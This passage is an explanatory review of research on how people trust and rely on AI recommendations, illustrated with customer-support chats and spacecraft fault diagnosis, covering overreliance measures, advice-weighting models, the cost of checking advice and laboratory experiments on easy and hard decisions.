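# How people use AI recommendations in customer support and space missions

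## Trust, reliance and the two settings

In customer support and spaceflight, AI assistants can suggest what a person should do next, while the person makes the final decision. An assistant may offer an answer to a customer's question, a diagnosis of a fault or a repair plan. Companies already use assistants in live customer chats, while much of the spaceflight research takes place in laboratories and simulated missions on Earth. Researchers in both fields want to know when people follow the advice and whether it improves their decisions.

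Suppose a support worker has four chats open, and one customer writes that a payment went through twice. A suggested reply appears beside the chat: the second charge is a temporary hold and will disappear within three working days. The support worker can send the reply, edit it, or ignore it and check the customer's account. Checking takes perhaps two minutes, while three other customers wait. If the suggestion is wrong, the customer will probably be back next week and be less patient.

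Suppose a crew member on the way to Mars sees the cabin's oxygen level falling. The AI assistant gives a likely cause, a fault in the unit that makes oxygen from water, and lists the repair steps. Close to Earth, the crew would ask Mission Control, but near Mars a radio signal can take more than twenty minutes each way. *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy* (Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski, 2022) gives such delays, along with limited bandwidth, as the reason NASA wants onboard systems to take over work that Mission Control now does. If the diagnosis is wrong, the crew could spend hours repairing a working machine while the air escapes somewhere else.

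### Trust and reliance

Most researchers use the distinction between trust and reliance from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of how people work with autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's recommendations. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by watching what people do.

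Lee and See place trust and reliance in a chain taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so other factors can affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automated system and intend to use it, but not rely on it because they have no time to switch it on or decide that doing so isn't worth the effort.

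People also rely on AI they do not trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained of invented facts and shallow reasoning in AI answers, and one called AI "terrible at math". They used it anyway: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". A space crew that cannot get help from Earth in time is in much the same position. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time limits, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision.

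Still, trust and reliance are related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher scores on a trust questionnaire followed an AI system's advice more often. The correlation was moderate (0.425) and accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the advice. Participants with lower scores also made more use of the underlying evidence. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A preference may not affect behaviour at all. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants liked the AI's advice better than a person's, but neither changed what they did when their behaviour carried a reward. So if support workers like their assistant, their manager can infer rather little about which of its suggestions they send.

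### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

For advice that is plainly right or wrong, and that a person either follows or rejects, there are four possible results.

| | The person follows it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct reliance | Underreliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation, as when the support worker relies on one to promise that the second charge will disappear, and it stays. Underreliance means rejecting a correct recommendation that would have improved the decision, as when the crew member dismisses a correct diagnosis and spends the afternoon looking for a leak that does not exist. Adherence is the share of all recommendations that a person follows, whether right or wrong. The table's left-hand column contains the recommendations that were followed.

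Adherence alone is a poor measure of decision quality, as Schoeffer and colleagues show with a small example. An assistant gives advice on ten yes-or-no decisions and is right on seven. Someone who follows all ten recommendations gets seven decisions right, and someone who rejects them all gets three right. A person who follows seven of the ten has an adherence of 70%, but could get all ten decisions right by following only the correct recommendations, or just four right by following the three wrong ones and four of the correct ones. If the assistant is good enough, a software change that merely makes people follow more advice can therefore raise accuracy without making them better at noticing the assistant's mistakes.

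One weakness of the table is that it counts a support worker who would have typed the same reply anyway under correct reliance, although the advice changed nothing. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by counting only the cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI system's. This requires knowing the person's own answer, so experiments often ask for a decision, show the advice, then ask again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed. The procedure shows clearly whether people changed their answer after seeing the advice, but a support worker with a queue of customers does not write a private answer before reading the suggested one. Writing an answer down first may also make people less willing to change it.

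Guo and colleagues object more fundamentally that the usual labels depend on how a decision turned out. Suppose an assistant is right nine times in ten, the person is right less often, and nothing on the screen shows which recommendations are wrong. Following every recommendation is then sensible, yet one decision in ten will be counted as overreliance. The labels also fail to distinguish between misjudging how often the system is right and being unable to tell its good advice from its bad in a particular case. In experiments that Guo and colleagues cite, people with AI help did better than people alone but worse than the AI system alone. This suggests underreliance, since following the advice every time would have produced better results. But when the errors in such experiments were counted, most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice, which is overreliance. Guo and colleagues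 propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

Most experimenters have kept the simpler labels. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance.

### Weight of advice

When the decision is a number, a person can also accept advice in part. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

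Suppose the crew member estimates that the remaining oxygen will last 200 hours, the assistant estimates 260, and the crew member settles on 230. The weight given to the advice is (230 − 200) ÷ (260 − 200) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the crew member stayed at 200 and 1 if they adopted 260. According to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), this weight is the most common measure in studies where people estimate, receive advice and then revise.

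*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites earlier research finding that people move their estimates only 30 to 35% of the way towards advice on average. Whether that is too little depends on how accurate the advice is compared with the person's own estimate.

The formula can give extreme weights when the advice is close to the first estimate. With a first estimate of 200, advice of 202 and a final answer of 206, the weight is 3. If the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined. Logg and colleagues follow the usual practice of setting values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. Averages can also mislead. An average of 0.5 could come from a group that splits the difference, or from one in which half the people ignore the advice and half copy it. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three studies of advice taking and found that the weights in each fell into three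 clusters, which suggests that some people choose between their own number and the advice while others blend the two.

A weight of zero also does not mean that the advice had no effect. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (2015), advice close to a person's first estimate often left the estimate unchanged but raised the person's confidence in it. This could matter a good deal on a spacecraft, because a crew member who feels confirmed may stop investigating. The measure cannot be used for a diagnosis or a chat reply when there is no midpoint between the person's answer and the assistant's, so researchers go back to counting which recommendations people follow and reject.

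### What "simple" and "complex" can mean

Raees and Papangelis report that people who lack expertise in a task rely more on AI advice, especially as the task becomes more complex. This finding is hard to apply without knowing what made the task complex, because researchers use "complex" to mean several things.

Task complexity, in the narrow sense, is the amount of information a decision requires and how many parts of it interact. This is close to the wording in the Inclusive Interaction Lab's *Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART)*, a questionnaire in which respondents rate whether a situation is "complex with many interrelated components". Resolving the double payment requires one page of account history. Falling oxygen may involve the cabin pressure, oxygen generator, valves and sensors, and a change in one can disguise a fault in another.

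Task uncertainty, unlike complexity, is how unpredictable the outcome remains after a person has used all the available information. A long tax calculation is complex but has one certain answer. Whether an angry customer will cancel after an apology is a short question, but nobody can answer it reliably, and an AI assistant will often be wrong too.

Reliance also depends on how much time and effort it takes to check a recommendation. Checking can be easy even when the problem is hard. Finding a leak may take a crew all day, but holding a detector to the valve that the assistant has named takes a minute. Ease of checking may matter more than how the software justifies its advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a person's ability to verify a claim independently was the better predictor of reliance. People also weigh the effort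 of checking against what is at stake. Raees and Papangelis contrast an email to one's boss, where a bad suggestion could embarrass the sender, with judging the mood of a tweet, where a wrong answer matters little and overreliance is more likely.

Time pressure and parallel tasks reduce the attention a person can give a problem without changing the problem itself. For example, a support agent can more easily spend two minutes looking through a customer's account with one chat open than with four.

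Customer support and space missions both involve simple and complex decisions, so we can't infer a decision's complexity from its setting alone. Support workers reset passwords, but they also deal with an app that crashes only on one model of phone, only since the last update, with nothing useful in the logs. A spacecraft crew may face two sensors that give different oxygen readings, or a clogged filter with one alarm and a well-rehearsed fix, which is simpler than many help desk problems. If a study found that astronauts rely on advice more than support workers do, it would therefore not show that complexity was the cause, because the two groups also differ in their training and in the consequences of their mistakes.

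Laboratory evidence only partly fills this gap. Raees and Papangelis note that studies often do not relate their measures of reliance to task difficulty, and 20 of their 22 studies tested novices. Steyvers and Kumar, in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, add that laboratory tasks can be simple enough for people to learn quickly when to use the advice. They suggest that in complex industrial or military systems, a person who does not understand how the system works may just follow its advice every time.

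### Measuring instruments

The most widely used trust questionnaire, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, has twelve statements, seven favourable to the system and five unfavourable. Respondents rate each from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"), and researchers often reverse the unfavourable ratings and average all twelve into one score. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this practice with 1,485 people, who watched videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, one performing well and the other failing. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single score did, though even the two-score version missed one of the researchers' own targets for a good fit. The two scores had a correlation of −0.70. People who trust a system more tend to distrust it less, but some are both confident and wary, which a single average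 cannot show.

A high trust score may also reflect how pleasant the software is to use. Marquez and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 31 people who had scheduled a crew's working day in Playbook, a NASA tool that highlights activities that break a constraint. The average score was 5.94 out of 7. People who found the tool more attractive or more efficient tended to give higher scores, but workload had no significant link with the scores. Playbook worked reliably throughout, so the experiment could not show whether trust would have fallen after an error.

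Researchers usually measure workload, the mental demand of a task as the person rates it, with the Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The overall score, usually from 0 to 100, is a weighted average of the six ratings. The people using Playbook averaged 44. A lower score with an assistant is ambiguous, because the software may have removed work or the person may have stopped checking.

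*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) follows the psychologist Mica Endsley in dividing situation awareness into three levels: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. It cites an experiment in which an operator understood the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none. This is one reason to measure awareness whenever an assistant takes over part of a diagnosis.

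The Situational Awareness Rating Technique measures situation awareness by self-report, usually after the task. People rate the demands on their attention, the attention they had to give and their understanding of the situation. The guide *Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)* defines the score as understanding − (demand − supply), so ratings of 5 for understanding, 6 for demand and 4 for supply give 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. Self-ratings can be misleading because someone who missed an alarm does not know it and may rate their understanding highly. Green and colleagues report that the technique predicts mission performance only weakly.

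Some measures of customer support do not depend on the worker's opinion. Many companies ask customers to rate a chat when it ends, though a rating can reflect a friendly manner as much as a correct answer, and only some customers reply. Companies can also count retrials, which are customers who return with the same problem within a set period, as a sign that the first answer did not solve it. This count leaves out customers who gave up or left for a competitor. Neither figure shows whether the support worker followed the assistant, so a researcher also needs a record of which suggestions appeared and which ones the worker sent. Diagnoses of simulated spacecraft faults are easier to score. In tests of Daphne-AT, an assistant for diagnosing these faults, the researchers know the true cause because they created the fault themselves.

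## When following advice should help, in theory

Whether a person should follow an AI assistant depends on how accurate each of them is, how often they make the same mistakes, and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. Astronauts and support agents don't know these things exactly. In a theoretical model, researchers can assume values for them, calculate the best decision, and use it as a standard for judging what people actually do.

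### Combining two estimates

Suppose again that a crew member and an assistant each estimate how many hours of oxygen remain. Both are right on average. The crew member's errors have a spread (standard deviation) of 20 hours, and the assistant's have a spread of 10. Their errors are independent, so when the crew member guesses too high, the assistant is no more likely than usual to do the same.

The crew member gives the assistant's estimate a weight w and their own estimate the remaining 1 − w. This is the weight of advice again, except that the crew member is now choosing it. Variance is the square of the spread, and for independent errors the variance of the combined estimate is

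combined variance = w² × AI variance + (1 − w)² × human variance

Raising w slightly adds error from the assistant at a rate of 2w × AI variance, and removes error from the person at a rate of 2(1 − w) × human variance. The combined variance is smallest where the two rates are equal, and solving for w gives

best AI weight = human variance ÷ (human variance + AI variance)

If the crew member's estimate has a spread of 20 hours and the assistant's has a spread of 10, the variances are 400 and 100, so the best weight for the assistant's estimate is 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8. The combined estimate has a spread of about 9 hours, a little better than the assistant's 10. If the crew member moves only a third of the way towards the advice, which is about what people usually do, the spread is nearly 14 hours.

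Suppose several sensors fail and the crew member's spread doubles to 40 hours, while the assistant's stays at 10. The best weight rises to 1,600 ÷ 1,700, or 0.94. But the failure might also affect the assistant, and if both spreads rise to 40 hours, the best weight falls to 0.5. The task is equally hard for the crew member in both cases, but they should rely on the assistant more in the first and less in the second. Difficulty therefore justifies more reliance only if it reduces the person's accuracy proportionally more than the assistant's. A crew member who feels lost has some evidence about their own accuracy but little about the assistant's.

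The assumption of independent errors matters too. A crew member and an assistant who read the same faulty sensor will tend to be wrong in the same direction. If r is the correlation between their errors, the formula becomes

best AI weight = (human variance − r × human spread × AI spread) ÷ (human variance + AI variance − 2r × human spread × AI spread)

In the original example, a correlation of 0.5 gives the assistant's advice a weight of (400 − 100) ÷ (500 − 200) = 1. The crew member's own estimate then adds nothing, so the best policy is to copy the assistant. Steyvers and Kumar describe a similar limit for classification tasks, such as deciding what a picture shows. A person paired with an AI system can outperform two people or two AI systems if the gap in accuracy between the person and the AI stays below a threshold that depends on how correlated their errors are. Steyvers and Kumar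 also note that advice that differs a lot from a person's own thinking may be the most useful statistically, but people may not see it as useful.

### Choosing which advice to follow

Diagnoses and chat replies can't be averaged, so the person has to choose which recommendations to follow. In the earlier example of an assistant that is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions, a person who follows seven recommendations can score anywhere from 40% to 100%. For each wrong recommendation they accept, they also reject a right one, so they get two more decisions wrong.

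A person who cannot tell good advice from bad would, on average, accept 70% of the right recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate the expected score as 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Following every recommendation would have scored 70%, so choosing which ones to follow lowers the person's score by 12 percentage points.

Rejecting too much advice also limits the best possible score. With this assistant, someone who follows 40% or less of its recommendations cannot beat it, however well they choose. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, they have to follow more than 80% to have a chance of beating it. A person who follows almost everything can still do better than the assistant, as long as most of the advice they reject is wrong.

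People may also outscore the assistant by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a person who follows seven of the ten recommendations, chosen at random, has an 18.3% chance of doing so. A small experiment may therefore report complementarity, where person and assistant together beat either alone, when the result is only due to chance. Schoeffer and colleagues also re-examined a published experiment in which people followed about 86% of the advice and were right 61.5% of the time, while the AI system was right about 67% of the time. The participants had rejected more right recommendations than wrong ones.

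In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting wrong advice produces the right answer, but a crew member who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the real fault, with less time left. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013), an analysis from the expert-system years that went online much later, accounts for this lost time. In its example, the computer aid is right 70% of the time and the unaided user 60%. The user considers each recommendation, accepts half of them regardless of quality, and is right only 40% of the time after a rejection because time has run short. Overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55%, worse than either the aid or the person alone.

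Accuracy rises to 66% if the user accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. It rises to 68% with a less accurate aid, right only 55% of the time, if the user accepts 90% of its right advice and 10% of its wrong advice. So a company could do better with a less accurate assistant whose mistakes are easy to spot, although the example assumes a very perceptive user. Lehner and colleagues suggest teaching users roughly how the aid works, or having it flag cases where its advice is doubtful.

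### Relying too much, or on the wrong advice

People can lose accuracy by following advice too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues use their ideal decision-maker to measure these losses separately.

In an invented example, a support worker and an assistant disagree in 100 chats, and exactly one of them is right each time. The assistant is right in 40 of the 50 billing chats and 20 of the 50 technical ones. Always following the assistant gives 60 right answers, and never following it gives 40. Guo and colleagues call the better result, 60, the baseline. An ideal decision-maker would follow the assistant on billing and the support worker on technical questions, for 40 + 30 = 70 right answers. This is the benchmark, and the ten extra answers are the most the pair can gain from working together.

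Now suppose the support worker follows the assistant in 60 of the 100 chats, 30 of each type. The worker gets 52 right answers, 18 below the benchmark of 70. Someone who followed it 60 times but chose the chats as well as possible would get 68. The gap between 70 and 68 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the assistant 60 times instead of the ideal 50. The gap between 68 and 52 is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong chats.

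By this definition the support worker is overrelying, and a manager might tell them to follow the assistant less. But if they follow it in only 50 chats, 25 of each type, they get only 50 right answers. They would do better to learn that the assistant is poor at technical questions.

Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI system more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for very little of the loss, most of which came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their judgement, so the experiment was a poor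 test of complementarity. In an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, people who gave an answer before seeing the advice had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss.

The benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is a different text, because an ideal decision-maker fitted to the results can seem to perform better than anyone could have without knowing those results. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with cases sorted into groups, which underestimates the ideal decision-maker's performance, and reached the same conclusions. Their method also assumes that the person chooses either their own answer or the AI system's, which isn't true of a support worker who edits a suggested reply.

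### When checking is worth it

A person who cannot tell good advice from bad at a glance can often find out by checking. The check is worth making when

chance of catching an error × chance the advice is wrong × loss from the error > cost of checking

The figures below are illustrative, not measured. The loss is whatever the person would save by catching the error now instead of dealing with it later.

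| | Routine refund | Hard technical fault | Life-support fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the advice is wrong | 2% | 30% | 5% |
| Chance a check catches the error | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| Loss from the error | 30 minutes | 120 minutes | 10,000 minutes |
| Expected saving from checking | 0.54 minutes | 18 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Cost of checking | 2 minutes | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Check? | No | Yes, narrowly | Yes |

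For the refund, accepting the advice unchecked is sensible even though the advice will sometimes be wrong. If the software showed the relevant line of the customer's account beside the suggestion, checking would take 20 seconds and be worth doing every time.

The technical fault is a harder problem. The advice is wrong more often, which makes checking more valuable, but a check also takes longer and catches a smaller share of the errors. If the support worker's chance of catching an error fell from 50% to 40%, the expected saving would be 14.4 minutes, less than the time the check takes. A sensible person might therefore check advice either more or less often when the problem is harder.

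The life-support check is worth making if the assistant is wrong more than about once in 300 times. Ten thousand minutes, about a week, is a poor measure of what a crew member's life is worth. The calculation also assumes that the crew has 20 minutes to spare, but if air is escaping quickly, the delay may be the greatest danger. With a repair plan, the crew must also decide which steps to check. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models this decision for AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, counting only the time involved. It proposes that future versions of the model add compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the system seems to be.

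Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, use similar reasoning to explain overreliance. They argue that people weigh, though not necessarily consciously, the effort of doing the task or checking the answer against the benefit of being right, and often decide that checking isn't worth it. Other researchers had attributed overreliance to mental shortcuts or excessive trust.

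This may explain why explanations often failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments. In one, reading the explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage it explained, so it saved people no work. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would help more when the task is hard but the explanation is easy to check. They also predicted less overreliance when explanations are easier to understand and when a correct answer earns a larger reward. They tested these predictions with mazes, where checking a route drawn on the screen can be much easier than finding one.

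The person who decides whether to check an AI recommendation may not be the one who suffers if it is wrong. A customer who gets a wrong refund may come back to a different support worker, after the first has closed the chat and improved their figures. A space crew, by contrast, has to live with its own mistakes. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model workers whose own interests differ from their employer's. Such workers can hand over too much to the AI system and check too little, even without any bias or misunderstanding. Arbitrarily small differences in how well two workers check can also lead to sharply different behaviour, much as the change from 50% to 40% did for the technical fault. A manager who wants more checking may get better results by changing how work is judged than by warning people about overtrust.

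People often have to decide how long to check an AI system's recommendation, as well as whether to check it at all. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) assumes that the chance of having missed an error falls exponentially the longer someone checks. In the main example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it is as bad as losing 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI system's error rate exceeds 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. At ten times that rate, the best checking time is about 11.5 minutes.

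In Lijo's model, a person who knows the AI system's error rate and checks for the best length of time will miss errors in 0.85% of tasks, whatever the error rate is, as long as it stays above 0.85%. If the system improves, the person checks less, so the work gets faster but no more accurate. Making errors easier to find does improve accuracy. If finding one took two and a half minutes on average, the person would miss errors in only 0.42% of tasks.

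Misjudging the error rate wastes time, especially when people overestimate the system's reliability. In Lijo's example, someone who thinks the system is ten times more reliable than it is can save about 12 minutes on each task, but loses more than 33 minutes overall once the time lost to missed errors is included. Someone who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about 7 minutes. This favours caution with an unfamiliar assistant. The exact results depend on the exponential assumption and on each task containing at most one important error. Lijo's own experiment used AI reviewers, not people, and did not test whether easier checking improves accuracy.

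*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated people who could solve a task alone, accept an AI answer or check it. The overreliance score, which weights each unchecked answer by how wrong it is, rose from about 0.02 on easy tasks to 0.38 on hard tasks with a poor AI system. With a good one it reached 0.16 on hard tasks. This is weak evidence about real people, because Biswas built the simulation so that checking takes more effort and catches fewer errors as tasks get harder. A more useful calculation is how much overreliance would remain under perfect judgement. If accepting without checking is the best policy and the answer is right 80% of the time, half right 10% and wrong 10%, even someone with perfect judgement would score 0.15.

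### The Theory of Technology Dominance

These models describe what people should do given certain costs and probabilities. The Theory of Technology Dominance describes when professionals actually rely on an expert system and what happens to their judgement when they do. Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed it in 1998, after large accounting firms had invested heavily in expert systems and then largely abandoned them. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates and revises the theory. It defines reliance as making the system's reasoning and output part of one's own decision, which is broader than following its recommendation.

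According to the theory, reliance depends on four things. Task experience is how skilled a person is at the task and how far they have developed their own way of doing it. Task complexity is how much the task taxes the person's mental abilities. Familiarity is how comfortable they are with the system from past use or training. Cognitive fit is how closely the system's way of solving a problem matches an expert's usual way.

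Arnold and Sutton predict that among people with low to moderate experience, those with less experience rely more on a system's advice. *The Role of Complexity within Intelligent Decision Aids on User Reliance* (Williams, 2020), a dissertation that also tests the theory on company records, explains this by mental effort. A novice has no better alternative to the advice, so they gain nothing by rejecting it. An experienced person does have an alternative, and uses the system only if that takes less effort than working alone.

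The theory predicts that experienced people will rely on AI recommendations more for complex tasks than for simple ones, and more still if they know the system well and its reasoning resembles theirs. A new support worker would accept most suggested replies, whether the problem was simple or complex. A veteran would ignore the suggestions for password resets but might consult the assistant about a crash that affects only one phone model. An astronaut with years of training would consult an AI system about a complicated oxygen fault if they had practised with it and its approach to the fault was roughly the same as a flight controller's.

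The theory also predicts whether reliance helps. An expert working with an expert system should make better decisions, as two colleagues might together. A novice using the same system risks making worse ones, because they may enter the wrong information and cannot tell when the answer is unreasonable. Arnold and Sutton expect people who use such systems to lose skill in the long run, and their profession's knowledge to grow more slowly. Sutton and colleagues cite a company that withdrew its tax-planning software after a few years and found that the employees who had once done the work could no longer do it. Such a loss of skill would be a serious problem for a crew whose assistant failed halfway to Mars.

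Sutton and colleagues know of only one experiment, by Hampton in 2005, that tested all four predictions about reliance together. It supported the predictions about experience, complexity and fit, but could not properly test familiarity because every participant reported high familiarity. The 2022 revision limits the prediction about complexity to people with moderate or high experience. It also replaces cognitive fit with "cognitive congruence", which depends on how the user thinks an expert would work, because many experienced people do not know the best method.

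The definition of complexity makes the theory harder to test. If complexity means how demanding a task is for the person doing it, the same oxygen fault is complex for a novice and simple for an expert, so an experimenter cannot vary complexity and experience separately. Defining complexity by the amount of information and the number of interacting parts avoids this problem, but an experiment that uses this definition tests a slightly different theory.

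### Predictions that experiments can test

The three accounts make different predictions about what happens when a task or a person changes.

| What changes | Best weighting | Cost of checking | Technology dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task gets harder for the person but not for the assistant | More reliance | More unchecked acceptance if checking also gets harder | More reliance by experienced people |
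| The task gets harder for both, but the assistant loses more accuracy | Less reliance | More or less checking, depending on its cost and success | More reliance by experienced people |
| Checking gets easier | No change | Less overreliance | No direct prediction |
| Mistakes become more costly | No change | More checking and less overreliance | No direct prediction |
| The person gains experience | Less reliance if their accuracy improves | Less overreliance if they check faster or better | Less reliance at first, then dependent on complexity, familiarity and fit |

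The most informative test makes a task harder in a way that lowers both the person's and the assistant's accuracy, but the assistant's more. Someone who weighs the two estimates correctly should then rely on the assistant less, while the Theory of Technology Dominance predicts that an experienced person will rely on it more. To tell whether that extra reliance is a mistake, an experimenter has to measure how accurate the person and the assistant are on their own at each level of difficulty. Otherwise, relying on the assistant more for hard tasks could be good judgement, an effort to avoid work, or misplaced confidence in the assistant. Testing how the effort of checking advice affects reliance requires a separate experiment that varies only that effort and keeps the task and the advice the same.

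## Laboratory experiments on easy and hard decisions

The most direct way to test how difficulty affects reliance is to keep an assistant's accuracy constant while varying the difficulty of the decisions. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) summarises two experiments of roughly this kind. In both, people often relied appropriately on AI advice on easy decisions, but accepted much more wrong advice on hard ones. Following the AI more is sensible when one's own judgement gets worse, so this does not prove that people followed it too often on the hard decisions.

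### Biographies and noisy pictures

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people online to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Participants judged nine biographies alone, then 19 more with an AI system's answer above the text. Five of the AI system's answers were wrong. Participants did not know how accurate the system was and never learned which of their own answers were right.

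The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI help:

difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most popular answer − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

If everyone guessed among the five possible answers, each answer would get a share of about 0.2. Difficulty is therefore 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when everyone guesses. A biography counted as easy if its difficulty was below 0.25, meaning more than 80% of people chose the same answer, and as hard if its difficulty was above 0.5, meaning fewer than 60% did.

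One of the easiest biographies described a woman with a degree in elementary education who had begun her career at an elementary school. The AI system's answer was "professor". The hardest described the founder of a centre that uses movement, among other methods, to help children overcome learning difficulties. The AI system's answer was "psychologist" and the correct label was "teacher", but the text doesn't show which is right, and rereading it would not help much. In the terms of this reference, the hard biographies had higher task uncertainty than the easy ones but about the same task complexity.

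The table shows how a typical participant answered the biographies that the AI system got wrong. The percentages come from converting the results of the researchers' statistical model. The percentages for people with AI help cover the 103 participants who saw the AI system's answer without an explanation.

| Difficulty | Same wrong answer as the AI system, without seeing it | Same wrong answer, after seeing it | Right answer without AI help | Right answer with AI help |
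|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4% | 21% | 93% | 78% |
| Medium | 26% | 48% | 57% | 43% |
| Hard | 51% | 74% | 34% | 18% |

Participants agreed with wrong advice 21% of the time on easy biographies and 74% of the time on hard ones. But about half of them would have made the same mistake on a hard biography without an AI system. (The researchers had used 12 volunteers to identify and remove biographies like this, but the volunteers' answers did not predict the participants' answers well.) Seeing the advice raised the error rate by 17 percentage points on easy biographies and by a little over 20 on the others, a much smaller difference than the one in agreement rates.

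A fairer comparison counts only the people who would have avoided the mistake without the advice. The advice misled about 18% of them on easy biographies, 30% on medium ones and nearly half on hard ones, assuming that it never steered anyone away from a wrong answer. So people were easier to mislead on hard decisions, though the raw figures exaggerate the effect. The result for easy biographies surprised the researchers, who had expected the AI system to make little difference when people could easily decide for themselves.

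Participants did not seem to notice any of this. In an optional survey afterwards, 91 of them rated how much they had thought about the AI system's answer in each case, and their ratings were not significantly higher for hard biographies.

The experiment measured only the harm from wrong advice, because the researchers did not analyse cases where the AI system was right. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) studied both right and wrong advice in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*. They showed 34 people noisy pictures of things such as boats, birds and chairs. Participants had six seconds to choose one of four answers, then saw the AI system's choice and answered again. The AI system was right on 80% of the pictures at each of three levels of difficulty, so the task became harder only for the participants.

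The researchers estimated each participant's mental effort rather than relying on one difficulty rating for everyone, because a picture that is hard for one person may be easy for another. Participants wore a cap with 32 electrodes that recorded electrical activity in the brain. Mental effort tends to increase theta waves at the front of the head and reduce alpha waves towards the back. The researchers divided theta activity by alpha activity and used the ratio to sort each participant's pictures into low and high workload. The sorting matched the original easy and hard labels 79% of the time.

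On low-workload pictures, people were slightly more accurate than the AI system, and with its advice they did better than either alone. On high-workload pictures, people alone were much less accurate than the system, and even with its advice they did worse than the system alone. Their odds of resisting wrong advice were about a tenth of those on low-workload pictures, while their acceptance of right advice did not change significantly.

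Zhang and colleagues call this overreliance, and participants did accept far more wrong advice. But they would have scored higher if they had copied the AI system on every high-workload picture, so telling them to be more sceptical could have made their answers worse. As in the law-school experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people were following the wrong pieces of advice.

### Planning a trip

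In *Living in the Age of AI*, a doctoral dissertation from Delft University of Technology, Salimzadeh (2024) varied the uncertainty of the outcome and the amount of information people had to deal with. Neither experiment above varied the amount of information. In one of Salimzadeh's experiments, 258 people looked for the route that would take the least time and money. They had to consider four, eight or twelve features, such as traffic and weather. Half planned an immediate trip and had exact values for every feature. The others planned a trip for two weeks later and had ranges and probabilities.

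Each participant planned three trips. For each one, they chose a route, saw the AI system's recommendation and then made a final choice. The AI system was right on two of the three trips in every condition.

| | 4 features | 8 features | 12 features | Exact values | Ranges and probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI system's route | 18% | 26% | 34% | 22% | 31% |
| Accepted right advice after a wrong first choice | 22% | 33% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
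| Kept a right first choice despite wrong advice | 64% | 34% | 38% | 50% | 40% |
| Final choice was right | 79% | 58% | 61% | 72% | 60% |

All the differences across complexity levels were statistically significant overall, as were those for uncertainty except the fall from 50% to 40%.

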